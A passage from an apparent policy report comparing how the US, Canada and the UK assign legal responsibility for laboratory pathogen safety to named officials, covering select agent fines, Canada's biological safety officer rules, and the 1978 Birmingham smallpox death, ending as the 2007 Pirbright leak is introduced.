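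All 20 penalties were imposed on entities, not individuals. A Minnesota company paid the smallest, $12,000, for possessing a select agent without registering. The typical payment was about $50,000. A California laboratory's $450,000 penalty and Texas A&M's penalty together made up 60% of the total.

The HHS Office of Inspector General expressly blamed the Responsible Official in four of the 20 cases, in its public summaries and, for the last case, in *Florida Laboratory Agreed to Pay $50,000 for Allegedly Violating the Select Agent* (2014).

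| Year | Who paid | Amount | What the Responsible Official allegedly failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A South Carolina university | $50,000 | Apply for an amendment to the registration |
| 2007 | A California laboratory | $450,000 | Ensure compliance with shipping and packaging rules |
| 2008 | Texas A&M University | $1,000,000 | Know the regulations, obtain approvals and ensure that the university corrected problems |
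| 2014 | A Florida laboratory | $50,000 | Ensure compliance with the select agent regulations |

These four settlements account for almost two thirds of the money. The Inspector General evidently regards an official's failure as serious, but in these cases he penalised the employer for it.

The later settlements are similar. A Utah laboratory paid $250,000 for giving access to select agents to someone without clearance, who turned out to be legally barred from it (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations*, 2017). A Michigan laboratory paid $55,000 the same week for breaching the same clearance rule. A Florida company paid $100,000 in 2018 for sending a toxin to an unregistered buyer, and a Wisconsin laboratory paid $30,000 in 2022.

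The evidence that officials have escaped penalties is strongest for fines, because the Inspector General publishes settlements. It is weaker for other sanctions, because the government may have withdrawn an official's access approval without public notice, and an employer can dismiss an official quietly.

Some failures also never reached the Inspector General. In 2016 testimony, GAO found that the program had been inconsistent in referring cases where laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely, and had not referred two such incidents from 2014 at laboratories belonging to the health department, which includes CDC. The Washington Times (2016), citing USA Today, reported that regulators had secretly taken enforcement action against CDC's laboratories six times and had suspended one of the laboratories.

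An official who looked at this record would have little reason to expect a fine. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CDC found at least one possible breach at every inspection from 2013 to 2015, although many of these would have been minor. But the Inspector General was imposing fewer than two penalties a year, always on organisations.

### Scientists and compliance officials

Prosecutors have been more willing to charge scientists for their own actions. The best-known case is that of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The FBI investigated, and Butler soon faced 69 criminal charges, including lying to federal agents about the vials.

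In December 2003, a jury acquitted him of that charge and most of the other plague charges, but convicted him on 47 counts. Forty-four concerned money, mainly clinical trial payments he had diverted from the university. The other three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

Butler's case is a poor guide to the penalties a negligent Responsible Official could face. The jury convicted him of fraud and a shipment that were his own acts, and his guilt did not depend on whether Texas Tech had a compliance officer. The case may also have discouraged other scientists from reporting missing vials, since his own report set off the investigation.

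The program's enforcement scale also focuses on the people doing the work. Under the Federal Select Agent Program guidelines, regulators can stop the activities of one principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, while the rest of the laboratory carries on. They have no matching sanction for a Responsible Official who neglects the job. Most offences they refer to the FBI involve knowing acts.

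This difference is partly reasonable. A prosecutor can show who packed a parcel, but an official's failure to ensure compliance usually also involves other people's decisions. At Dugway, the managers who underfunded quality control were at least as responsible as anyone who was supposed to check it. Heavy fines on officials might also discourage capable people from taking a job with limited power over budgets. Still, a fine doesn't require proof of a crime, and the Inspector General has had the power to fine individuals throughout.

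### Does the official's personal risk deter anything?

One reading of this record is that the threat of losing months of research is what deters universities from breaking the rules. On this reading, the Responsible Official mainly passes demands and information between regulators and the university. It hardly matters that nobody fines the official, as long as the university listens when the official warns of a suspension. The Texas A&M settlement fits this reading well.

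Alternatively, the threat of penalties may work without being used. An official who fears a six-figure fine or the loss of a career may insist on reports and repairs that a bolder colleague would neglect. If so, the worst breaches never happen, and there is nobody to punish. An empty list of penalised officials would therefore be expected whether the threat worked perfectly or nobody carried it out.

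Dugway is a difficult case for this second view. Its Responsible Official faced the same maximum fines as any other, yet the laboratory kept shipping live anthrax for years, despite two sets of warnings. The official may not have known that the killing process was failing, in which case fear would have made little difference. But CDC's witness at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing said that batches had repeatedly shown growth after irradiation and been irradiated again, which should have shown that the safety margin was too small. An official who feared personal liability would have had good reason to ask about those batches.

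Dugway also fits the idea that the threat to the laboratory matters most, because Dugway faced little threat. The Inspector General did not fine federal laboratories, and CDC did not suspend Dugway after either of the earlier cases that Demske described. On balance, the record favours the view that the official is mainly a channel for that threat. But two prominent failures are too few to support a general conclusion, and congressional hearings do not cover laboratories where an anxious official prevented an accident.

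Researchers would get better evidence if the official's personal risk changed while the laboratory's stayed the same. If the Inspector General fined one Responsible Official and publicised it, researchers could compare officials whose employers had promised to pay any fine with officials who would have to pay it themselves. If the second group began stopping more experiments or getting repairs done sooner, the personal threat would be having an effect. If both groups reacted only when another laboratory was suspended, it probably would not. Accident reports alone would be a poor measure, because a more careful official may report more accidents without having more.

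The program's staff could also check how often employers replaced their Responsible Official after a serious inspection finding. A cluster of departures after such findings would suggest that officials do lose their jobs over them. Researchers would need the officials' earlier memos and budget requests to judge whether they deserved to, since a laboratory might get rid of the person who had been asking for repairs.

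Outsiders cannot currently do most of this work. A USA Today Network investigation, published by 13News Now, found that more than 100 laboratories had committed the most serious kinds of safety or security breach, and that federal regulators kept the laboratories' names secret.

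## Canada's biological safety officer and licence holder representative

Canada divides the work that American law gives to one Responsible Official. The licence holder carries the legal obligations, and the biological safety officer (BSO) monitors whether people follow the rules. Since 26 March 2026, an organisation applying for a licence must also designate a representative to deal with the government about the licence.

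Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act places most duties on the licence holder. The licence holder must explain the licence conditions to everyone working under them, keep a list of people who may enter the facility or connect to it remotely, and report accidents and missing pathogens. Scientists and technicians must also follow the conditions themselves.

### How someone becomes the safety officer

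Section 36 of the act requires an applicant to designate a qualified biological safety officer (BSO) before the health minister may issue a licence. The designation takes effect when the individual gives the minister written consent or begins to act as BSO, whichever comes first. Suppose Kettle Creek designates a new BSO on Monday, she starts inspecting rooms on Wednesday, and she sends in her consent the following week. She became the BSO on Wednesday, and would have even if she had never sent the consent. If the company designates an employee without telling her, and she does none of the work, she never becomes the BSO.

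If the biological safety officer stops serving, the licence holder must designate another "without delay" and inform the minister. The act does not specify a number of days or expressly require work to stop in the meantime. The minister may suspend a licence if a laboratory's work violates the act, and a long vacancy would probably be grounds for suspension. Designating an officer does not change anyone else's obligations, so a company cannot use the fact that it had one as a defence.

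The earlier text of section 36, which the Government of Canada dates from December 2015 to 25 March 2026, was nearly the same, but it provided that the officer "may exercise the powers and shall carry out the functions" in the regulations. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) changed this to "must exercise the powers and perform the duties and functions". The new wording, read literally, obliges the officer to use powers that were previously discretionary. An officer who suspects that a scientist is hiding something, for example, apparently must now demand the records. A court might give the change less weight, because the same amendments replaced "shall" with "must" in many other places as part of a general tidying of the language.

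A new residency rule may matter more in practice. The officer, the representative and any individual licence holder must ordinarily live in Canada, and an organisation that holds a licence must have been formed there. The minister can suspend or revoke the licence if any of them does not meet the rule. Existing licence holders have a grace period, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026). In urgent circumstances, the minister can vary a licence for up to 90 days even if someone does not meet the rule.

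The minister does not separately approve the officer. The licence must name the officer, and an application naming an obviously unqualified person would presumably fail, but a replacement can start work before any official has looked at her qualifications. She needs a security clearance only if she goes without a cleared escort into the rooms where people handle security-sensitive agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most susceptible to use as weapons.

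### Knowledge, tasks and one power

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) require the biological safety officer to know enough microbiology for the risks of the licensed work, through some combination of education, training and experience. No particular degree is necessary. The officer must also know the relevant legislation and the safety and security standards for that work. American law, by contrast, requires vetting of its official's background but not of their scientific knowledge.

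An individual licence holder who appoints herself as biological safety officer has nobody to check her work. The Public Health Agency of Canada recommends, but does not require, that she name an alternate contact to handle the officer's day-to-day responsibilities and cover short absences. At a one-room business, the alternate may well be her employee.

The officer checks that licence applications are accurate and complete, and communicates with the minister on the licence holder's behalf. Much of the remaining work is to "promote and monitor compliance" by arranging and recording training, inspecting rooms, auditing procedures and reporting the findings to the licence holder. The officer also helps write the safety manual and investigate accidents. Promoting and monitoring compliance is a more modest duty than ensuring it, which American law requires of its official. A Canadian officer who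 inspects properly and reports the findings has fulfilled this duty even if the laboratory keeps breaking the rules.

A scientist who wants to import or export a pathogen, or exchange one with another licensed laboratory, must inform the biological safety officer before making any arrangements. Anyone who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more communicable or more resistant to treatment must notify both the officer and the licence holder in writing. The officer can object in either case, but the regulations do not require her permission.

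The regulations give the biological safety officer one express power, to require records from "any person who conducts controlled activities authorized by the licence". Controlled activities include handling, storing and transferring pathogens, so the officer can demand a scientist's inventory or training file. Her power to demand records from the licence holder is less clear. An organisation that stores pathogens is arguably conducting a controlled activity, since the act counts organisations as persons. But other provisions mention the licence holder and the people conducting controlled activities separately, and the records provision mentions only the people. At Kettle Creek, the officer might therefore be unable to demand the maintenance budget and the operations director's emails about the Friday contract, although these records would best explain why nobody repaired the cabinet.

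The ban on obstructing the officer is a condition of every licence, so breaching it is an offence. The company would be in breach if its operations director locked the officer out of a room, but it would be hard to call it obstruction if she read the officer's report and did nothing.

The officer has no express power to stop an experiment or spend money on repairs. But a government inspector can order a licence holder to take any measure necessary to correct a breach. If the licence holder refuses, the inspector can have somebody else do it and charge the licence holder.

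### Who tells the minister

The officer must report directly to the minister if somebody finds that they have a pathogen the licence does not cover, or if a parcel of security-sensitive agents has not arrived within 24 hours of the expected time. In both cases the duty begins when the person concerned tells the officer.

If a technician at Kettle Creek pricks her thumb and might have infected herself, she must inform the licence holder without delay, and the licence holder must inform the minister. The officer may help to investigate, and would probably notify the minister on the company's behalf, but the company has the legal duty to report. Under the 2026 amendments, it must report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that an accident may have caused disease, where it previously needed grounds to believe so. The Public Health Agency of Canada also expects a follow-up report within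 30 days, or 15 if the accident involved a security-sensitive agent.

If somebody refuses to correct an ordinary breach, the government may never hear of it, because neither the act nor the regulations require the licence holder to pass on the officer's written report. They do not forbid the officer to contact the agency herself, but her formal role in dealing with the minister is to speak for her employer, so reporting that employer would take some courage.

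The agency can get around this problem through section 38 of the Government of Canada's act, which lets the minister order the officer to hand over any relevant information under the officer's control, including confidential business information. The officer must comply, and can cite the order if her employer complains. This power is useful when the agency already suspects something, but it does not help if the only sign of trouble is a memo in the company's files.

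No clause in the act specifically protects the officer from dismissal. Dismissing her for inspecting a room might count as obstruction, but the licence holder could give another reason. It must tell the minister who the new officer is, but it doesn't have to explain what happened to the previous one. If the officer has a security clearance, however, a licence holder that bars her from the facility must tell the minister and give its reasons.

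### The representative

Section 36.1 requires an organisation to designate an individual as its representative before it applies for a licence. The representative is the contact for all licence matters and may exercise any of the licence holder's powers or perform any of its duties. Future regulations may specify these tasks further. If the representative stops acting in the role, the organisation must designate another without delay. Designating a representative does not reduce anyone else's obligations.

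Under this wording, the representative may do almost anything for the licence holder but has to do very little beyond being the contact. Section 36.1 sets no qualifications. It also lacks the rule that a designation takes effect only when the person consents or begins to act, so a company could perhaps designate an administrator who did not know about it. In most organisations this will make the representative more like the contact persons in New York's AI law than like an executive who answers for safety. A company could appoint its operations director, and the licence would then at least name the person who controls the money, but the act does not require this.

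The Public Health Agency of Canada was already using the term "licence holder representative" for administrative purposes before 2026, so Parliament did not invent the role. The agency announced that a redesigned licence, expected in April 2023, would show the representative's name in a separate section. Older licences had put the name under "Issued to", which could easily suggest that an administrator held the licence personally. The agency also issued a statement, *Licence Holder and Licence Holder Representative*, to clarify the two terms.

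The official reason for adding the role to the act was clarity. Kimby Barton, who directs the agency's Centre for Biosecurity, said in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) that laboratories consulted in 2019 and 2020 had asked for clearer definitions of the safety officer, the licence holder and its representative. The residency rule was probably another reason. A company does not reside anywhere in the way a person does, so a government that wants someone within reach of its inspectors and courts needs the company to name an individual.

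The amendments, which were part of a budget bill, had broader aims. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Health in the 45th Parliament, 1st session*, the health minister, Marjorie Michel, attributed them to growth in Canadian vaccine and drug manufacturing and to changing threats. When a committee member asked whether the government had assessed the amendments' impact, Barton replied that it had not yet done so for the laboratories themselves, according to openparliament.ca. She said a cost-benefit analysis would accompany the regulations.

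### Offences and defences

Section 53 of the Canadian act makes any breach of the act or regulations an offence. Since section 36 requires the BSO to perform her functions, an officer who never inspected anything, or who knew of an uncorrected breach and failed to report it, could be personally prosecuted. An officer whose employer ignored her reports should be safe from prosecution, because her duties under the regulations are to monitor and report.

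The maximum penalties depend on the pathogen and the offender's state of mind. Risk Group 2 pathogens seldom cause serious disease, and treatments exist for them.

| Offence | Maximum penalty | Due diligence defence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach involving a Risk Group 2 pathogen | $250,000, six months in prison, or both | Usually |
| Other breach of the act or regulations | $1 million, five years, or both | Usually |
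| Failing to take reasonable precautions and so creating a public risk | Five years | Yes |
| The same, with wanton or reckless disregard for others | Ten years | No |
| Work with a prohibited agent, at present only the smallpox virus | $1 million, five years, or both | Yes |
| The same, knowingly | $5 million, 14 years, or both | No |
| Intentional release that creates a public risk | 14 years, or life if it kills or is likely to kill | No |

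To use the due diligence defence, the accused must establish that they took all due care to prevent the breach, so a sensible officer keeps copies of her inspection reports and memos. The defence is not available for knowingly working without a licence, knowingly giving the minister false information or knowingly obstructing an inspector.

The American rules have no such express defence for a Responsible Official. Canada's arrangement seems fairer to someone with so little power. It also gives her a reason to write down her warnings, which can be awkward for her employer.

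To convict a company, a prosecutor need only prove that an employee committed the offence in the course of the job. The company has a defence if it establishes both that it took all due care and that the offence happened without its knowledge or consent. Once the safety officer has reported an uncorrected breach in writing, the company will find it hard to claim ignorance. The act prevents prosecutors from using most accident reports against the person who made them, but this protection covers only reports under sections 12 to 15. The officer's report of a breach comes under the regulations, so it would probably be admissible.

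A director, officer or agent who authorised or acquiesced in an organisation's offence faces the penalties in the table. For a Risk Group 2 pathogen, Kettle Creek's operations director would risk up to six months in prison and a $250,000 fine. The act also allows a separate conviction for each day an offence continues, so leaving the cabinet broken for five working days could in theory raise the maximum fine to $1.25 million. She could plead due diligence as well, but would have to explain the Friday contract.

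Despite the title, the biological safety officer (BSO) is not automatically an "officer" under the act's provision on company officers. The French version of the act, which has equal authority, uses words for directors, executives and authorised agents in that provision, and gives the BSO a different title, *agent de la sécurité biologique*. The BSO could still be liable as an agent if she took part in an offence while acting for the company. The licence holder representative is more exposed to this risk because the whole job is acting for the company.

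The act does not stop an employer from paying an individual's fine. A prison sentence is harder to reimburse.

### One prosecution

At the Senate of Canada hearing in December 2025, a senator asked whether there had ever been a prosecution under the act. Barton said there had been one, of a scientist whom prosecutors had also charged under several other acts. As in the United States, the person prosecuted worked with pathogens. Barton did not mention charges against any BSO, representative or company director.

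A count of prosecutions leaves out warnings, orders and suspended licences, which an agency like this would use for most of its enforcement. Barton also said that an international evaluation before the pandemic had ranked Canada first for biosafety and third for biosecurity. Good compliance may therefore partly explain the lack of prosecutions, although a country's overall ranking is weak evidence of how its worst laboratories behave.

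Suspending a licence puts pressure on the licence holder, but it is slow outside emergencies. The decision takes effect 31 days after the licence holder receives notice, and a request for review puts it on hold. A committee of three experts then has 60 days or more to report. If the minister believes there is a serious and imminent danger, she can suspend the licence immediately by telephone.

Licences also expire after at most five years for Risk Group 2 pathogens, three for most in Risk Group 3 and one for Risk Group 4, which includes viruses such as Ebola. The agency can therefore review the named people in the most dangerous laboratories every year without alleging wrongdoing.

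Losing her security clearance is probably the sanction most likely to worry an individual BSO. Under the Government of Canada's regulations, a person whose clearance the minister has revoked cannot normally get another for five years. For someone who runs safety at a high-containment laboratory, that would be close to losing her profession. But this sanction affects few people. Barton told senators that Canada had two laboratories at the highest containment level and about 30 facilities working with security-sensitive agents. An officer at an ordinary hospital or food-testing laboratory may not hold a clearance.

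### The Winnipeg laboratory

The National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg belongs to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which also licenses and inspects pathogen laboratories. In March 2019 the laboratory sent Ebola and Henipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That July, two of its scientists lost access to the building during a security investigation, and the agency dismissed them in January 2021.

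Senator Marilou McPhedran raised the Winnipeg breaches at the Senate of Canada hearing. Barton said she knew of them but had not been directly involved. She described changes at the agency since then, including new governance measures and policies on research collaborations, conflicts and affiliations. Neither woman mentioned the laboratory's biological safety officer or asked what the licence holder had known. The members of Congress who questioned witnesses about Dugway had also overlooked its Responsible Official.

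Since December 2015, the licensing rules have required anyone planning to export a pathogen under a licence to tell the biological safety officer before making arrangements, and to take reasonable care that the recipient will follow its own country's safety and security standards. The officer should therefore normally have heard about the Wuhan shipment in advance. They could have asked for the paperwork and warned the laboratory's managers, but had no express power to stop the shipment.

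Other security breaches are harder for a safety officer to detect. A scientist can complete every training course and keep a perfect inventory while hiding a second employer abroad. Finding that out is a job for investigators, and it would be unfair to blame a BSO for missing it. But an officer who noticed unexplained visitors or odd requests for samples would have needed someone independent to report them to.

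That would have been difficult at Winnipeg within the licensing system. The act binds the federal government, so federal laboratories need licences too. The officer would report an uncorrected breach to the licence holder, which at Winnipeg would be the agency or somebody within it. The licence holder would report an accident to the minister, but the report would go to licensing staff at the same agency. If the minister suspended the licence and the laboratory asked for a review, the minister would choose one member of the review committee and the laboratory, which is part of the minister's own portfolio, would choose another. A fine would only move public money between government accounts, as it would have done at Dugway.

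The agency did act on the problem. It removed the scientists and eventually dismissed them, and its licensing staff may well have been willing to challenge colleagues in Winnipeg. But any employer can dismiss staff without a licensing system. There is no public evidence that anyone in the named roles helped to uncover the breaches in this case or was held accountable for failing to.

Some of the reforms address insiders more directly. Since January 2026, laboratories at the highest containment level have had to meet about 70 additional security requirements as a condition of their licences. The amending act also restricts who may enter a laboratory with security-sensitive agents, connect to it remotely or see sensitive information about what it holds, but these provisions were not yet in force in late May 2026. They will probably change private laboratories more than Winnipeg because, as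 Barton told senators, everyone who works in a federal facility already needs a security clearance. A simpler reform for Winnipeg would be to send a copy of the safety officer's written reports to somebody outside the agency.

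## UK licence holders, the 1978 smallpox death and the 2007 Pirbright leak

British law on dangerous pathogens places duties on the organisation, which different rules call the licence holder, the employer or the occupier. It has no post like the American Responsible Official or the Canadian biological safety officer. The organisation must usually take advice from somebody competent, but that adviser does not answer to the government for compliance. The main way to prosecute an individual is through a general rule about directors and managers, which applies only if the organisation has committed an offence.

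Two accidents shaped this system. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox that came from a laboratory on the floor below, where officials had relied on one professor to keep the work safe. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from the Pirbright research site in Surrey through broken drains.

### Four sets of rules

A laboratory in England needs a licence to possess any of the animal pathogens listed in the *Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008*, such as the viruses that cause rabies and foot-and-mouth disease. Wales and Scotland have matching orders. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, issues the licences in all three countries. According to HSE's *Guidance for licence holders on the containment and control of specified animal pathogens* (2024), the licence holder is usually an organisation and rarely an individual. Someone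 authorised to act for the organisation must sign the application, but the organisation is responsible for meeting the licence conditions.

Under the standard conditions, the licence holder must appoint one or more competent persons to help it comply, unless this would be inappropriate. An organisation without a suitable employee can use an outside consultant. For one laboratory working with a single lower-risk pathogen, the competent person may be the scientist who leads the research, although HSE then expects some independent review. The competent person only advises the organisation, which must itself prevent breaches.

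This adviser has a lower formal status than the American and Canadian officers but a better claim to resources. The licence requires its holder to give competent persons adequate time and means, including money, according to the guidance. In the United States, the official's influence over the budget appears only in guidance. If Kettle Creek were in Leeds and worked with a listed animal virus, giving its adviser one afternoon a week to cover ninety staff might breach its licence even before any cabinet failed. The company would also need a written policy on the resources that containment requires, which would make it harder for the operations director to treat the repair as a favour to the safety staff.

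An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which orders the licence holder to fix it by a set date. If the work may seriously harm animals, a prohibition notice can stop it at once. Breaking a licence condition is also an offence under the Animal Health Act 1981. The act's general penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine, or both, but most licence holders are organisations, which a court can't imprison, so the risk for them is a fine.

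Two sets of workplace regulations cover other laboratory work. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require whoever carries out work with these organisms, normally the organisation, to assess the risks, contain the organisms and notify HSE. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require employers to protect people from biological agents at work. Both implement European directives that called for notifications to name the person responsible for safety. The regulator may therefore receive a name as information about the employer's arrangements, but the duties stay with the employer. Breaching health and safety regulations is an offence under section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*.

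A separate law, Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, covers security and places its duties on the occupier of the premises. The occupier must notify the government before keeping a listed pathogen or toxin there. The police can then inspect the security, order improvements and demand a list of everyone with access, including their dates of birth, addresses and nationalities. Once the occupier has supplied a list, a new person must normally wait 30 days for access. But the act doesn't require the occupier to name anyone as responsible for security. The British Pharmacological Society's *Legal obligations for laboratories holding certain pathogens* reproduces a reminder of these duties from the Home Office and an industry body, which asked readers to pass the information to "the relevant person in your organisation".

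| Rules | Who holds the duty | Named individual | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008 | Licence holder | None, but the holder must normally appoint a competent adviser | Six months in prison, a fine, or both |
| Contained use regulations 2014 | Whoever carries out the work | No statutory officer | Two years, an unlimited fine, or both |
| Hazardous substances regulations 2002 | Employer | No statutory officer | Two years, an unlimited fine, or both |
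| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 | Occupier | None | Five years, a fine, or both |

### When a director is guilty too

Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is guilty of a company's offence under the act or its regulations if the offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect. In her slides *Dealing with the controlling mind*, the HSE inspector Helen Turner defines consent as knowing what is going on and agreeing to it, connivance as only knowing, and neglect as failing in an obligation or duty regarding it.

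Neglect matters most in a large organisation, where a director can easily avoid hearing bad news. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they remain ignorant. If Kettle Creek's operations director told the administrator to keep safety memos off her desk, that instruction would probably make her position worse. A convicted director can be disqualified from acting as a director, as well as fined or imprisoned.

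The courts have read the word "manager" narrowly. In *R v Boal* (1992), a case about fire precautions at a London bookshop, the Court of Appeal held that the word, in a similarly worded act, covers people with real power to decide company policy. That probably excluded the shop's assistant general manager. On this reading, section 37 would cover Kettle Creek's operations director but probably not its safety adviser, which is sensible because the director controls the money.

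The security law's wider version of the rule is harsher on junior staff, because a laboratory manager who holds the keys could be guilty through neglect despite having no say over the budget for locks.

Section 37 also does not cover breaches of animal pathogen licences, because these are offences under the Animal Health Act, and the 2008 order has no similar clause. If a director neglected the containment of unmodified foot-and-mouth virus, which very rarely infects people, a prosecutor would have to find another offence or show that the director had actively helped with the breach. If the laboratory had genetically modified the virus, the contained use regulations would apply, and so would section 37. It is hard to see why a director's liability should depend on whether the virus was modified.

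The other difficulty is that section 37 identifies the people responsible only after something has gone wrong. Senior managers in British banks have written statements of what they are responsible for, but a university vice-chancellor and a head of department could each believe that the other answers for a laboratory. A prosecutor would have to reconstruct their duties from minutes and emails. Individuals can be prosecuted more simply under section 7 of the act, which requires every employee to take reasonable care for the safety of others. It covers scientists and safety advisers as well as managers, and a prosecutor can use it without proving that the employer did anything wrong.

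### Laboratories that belong to the Crown

Government departments and their agencies, known as Crown bodies, do some of Britain's most dangerous laboratory work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, for example, is part of the Ministry of Defence. The Animal and Plant Health Agency, whose main laboratories are at Weybridge, is part of Defra, the environment and farming department.

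An act of Parliament binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. Section 48 of the Health and Safety at Work Act binds the Crown to the act's safety duties but not to its sections on offences and enforcement notices. A Crown laboratory must therefore protect its staff and neighbours, but HSE cannot prosecute it for failing to. This exemption reflects an old idea that the Crown, which brings prosecutions in its own name, cannot sensibly prosecute itself. A fine would also only move money between public bodies, as at Dugway.

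HSE instead uses a procedure called a Crown censure. It holds a formal meeting with the Crown body, presents the evidence that would otherwise have justified a prosecution, and records the failure. A censure may embarrass the body, but no court tests the evidence, and the body receives no conviction or fine.

Crown immunity doesn't protect individuals, because section 48 applies the offences to people working for the Crown. HSE could therefore prosecute a technician at Porton Down for carelessly endangering a colleague, even though it could not prosecute the laboratory. Her senior managers would be at less risk of prosecution, because section 37 depends on an offence by the organisation, and the Crown cannot commit one under this act.

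Parliament has since made an exception for deaths in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A jury can convict a government department under the Act if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Only an organisation can commit this offence, so senior managers cannot be convicted of it, even when their conduct proves the case against the department.

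Universities are not Crown bodies, so Crown immunity played no part in the Birmingham prosecution.

### Janet Parker and Henry Bedson

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer in the anatomy department of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978. She developed a rash, which a doctor thought was a drug reaction. On 24 August she went into hospital, where doctors suspected smallpox and sent samples to the regional smallpox laboratory, one floor below her department. Henry Bedson, the professor in charge of that laboratory, examined them under an electron microscope and saw particles typical of a pox virus. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and more than 300 people went into quarantine.

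The government asked a panel under Professor R. A. Shooter to investigate. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) describes a safety system that depended heavily on Bedson. The laboratory lacked an airlock, a shower and other things that the national code for the most dangerous pathogens called for. In 1976 an expert panel, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, nevertheless recommended that the laboratory continue. Its reasons included Bedson's reputation as a careful virologist, a good vaccination programme, and an assurance that a few named people would do the work under his personal supervision. The group's inspector had spent half a day there and had not compared the laboratory with the code item by item.

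The health department sent the approval to Bedson and asked him to seek fresh clearance if the staff, facilities or work changed significantly. All three changed over the next two years, but he did not seek clearance again.

By then Bedson was running a department and had little time for the laboratory. A doctoral student who had not been named to the inspector did much of the work. She told the inquiry that he had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. A trainee straight from school was allowed to handle the virus after nine months. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains, and the pace of work rose perhaps tenfold as the laboratory hurried to finish before its smallpox research ended that December. Staff handled some open virus outside the safety cabinet and touched equipment in the outer room with contaminated gloves.

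Other people should have been able to notice, but Bedson held many of the relevant posts himself. He headed the department, was responsible for safety in the smallpox laboratory, and chaired the university committee that supervised work with dangerous organisms. That committee had not met since February 1977. In 1975 he had joined the team that inspected his own department, and he also belonged to the national advisory group. The duties of the department's two safety officers did not cover the smallpox laboratory. When somebody there dropped a tray of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, Bedson was told but the safety officers never heard about it. Shooter called all this a "conflict of responsibility".

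Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visited in May 1978 and found that the laboratory did not meet WHO's recommendations. WHO asked for some improvements but let the work continue until the end of the year. WHO wrote to Bedson but did not tell the university or the health department. Bedson told the university only after Parker's diagnosis.

Bedson held every role at Birmingham, which left nobody to question his judgement. The same arrangement worked well for Kettle Creek's founder when she worked alone. Bedson had the authority that American inspectors have sometimes found Responsible Officials lack, and the inquiry found no evidence that the university had refused him money for safety. But he didn't have enough time to supervise the work, and the university had no reliable way of finding this out.

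On 28 August Bedson sat on a local committee set up to trace the source of the infection, where he answered questions about his own laboratory. When asked whether its safety procedures were adequate, he replied that a week earlier he would have said they were. Parker's illness and the reaction of the press and public distressed him greatly. He took his own life in early September, aged 49, a few days before she died.

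### The prosecution of the university

HSE prosecuted the University of Birmingham for breaching health and safety law. Magistrates heard the case in October 1979 and dismissed it without publishing their reasons. The government had held back Shooter's report because of the legal proceedings and published it in July 1980. In a foreword, the minister responsible, Patrick Jenkin, noted that the university took the result to mean it was "in no way at fault" and that it considered much of the report's assessment incorrect.

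The experts disagreed about how the virus had reached Parker. Shooter thought it had probably either travelled up a service duct to a room where she often used the telephone, or reached her through contact with a visitor from Bedson's department. Expert witnesses for the university argued that the duct theory was highly improbable. In a review of Mark Pallen's book *The Last Days of Smallpox*, Mortimer (2019) reports that somebody close to the events suggested to Pallen that Parker may have gone into one of the pox laboratories herself. Nobody offered evidence of such a visit at the time.

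A modern prosecutor might not need to prove the route of infection. In a 1993 case about *Legionella* bacteria in the cooling system of London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only that the museum had exposed the public to a risk, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The same reasoning would probably apply to a university's duty to its own employees. The university would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, and it would struggle to explain the poor training and the work outside the cabinet. However, the magistrates in 1979 gave no reasons, so it isn't certain that doubts about the route of infection decided the case.

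Bedson took much of the public blame, although he was never tried. The university, which Shooter considered ultimately responsible for the laboratory's safety, was prosecuted but not convicted. The advisory group's reports carried a notice that neither the group nor its inspector was legally liable for its advice. The inquiry criticised the group, the health department and WHO, but none of them was tried. In 1981 Parker's husband received £25,000 in compensation.

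If Bedson had lived, HSE could have considered charging him under section 7 with failing to take reasonable care. A charge under section 37 would have been harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have had to show both that a head of department counted as a manager or similar officer of the university and that the university had committed an offence. The magistrates' decision suggests that the university's offence would have been difficult to prove.

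A law requiring a named officer might not have prevented the accident. The university would very likely have named Bedson, whom the health department already treated as the person in charge. A rule against one person running the laboratory and checking its safety would have been more useful. Shooter's panel recommended regular inspections by people outside the department, annual government reviews and central monitoring of letters from outside bodies such as WHO. It also wanted the law to require laboratories to tell the authorities before working with the most dangerous pathogens, because the existing system was voluntary. Regulations made this notification compulsory in 1981.

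### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in Surrey, near a research site at Pirbright. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health studied the virus there, and the company Merial used it to make vaccines. Raleigh (2007), in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*, reports that a third occupant, Stabilitech, was also working with the strain found in the outbreak. Defra licensed the work and paid for some of the institute's research. A House of Commons committee later concluded that the outbreak "almost certainly" began at Pirbright (Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, *Sixth Report*).

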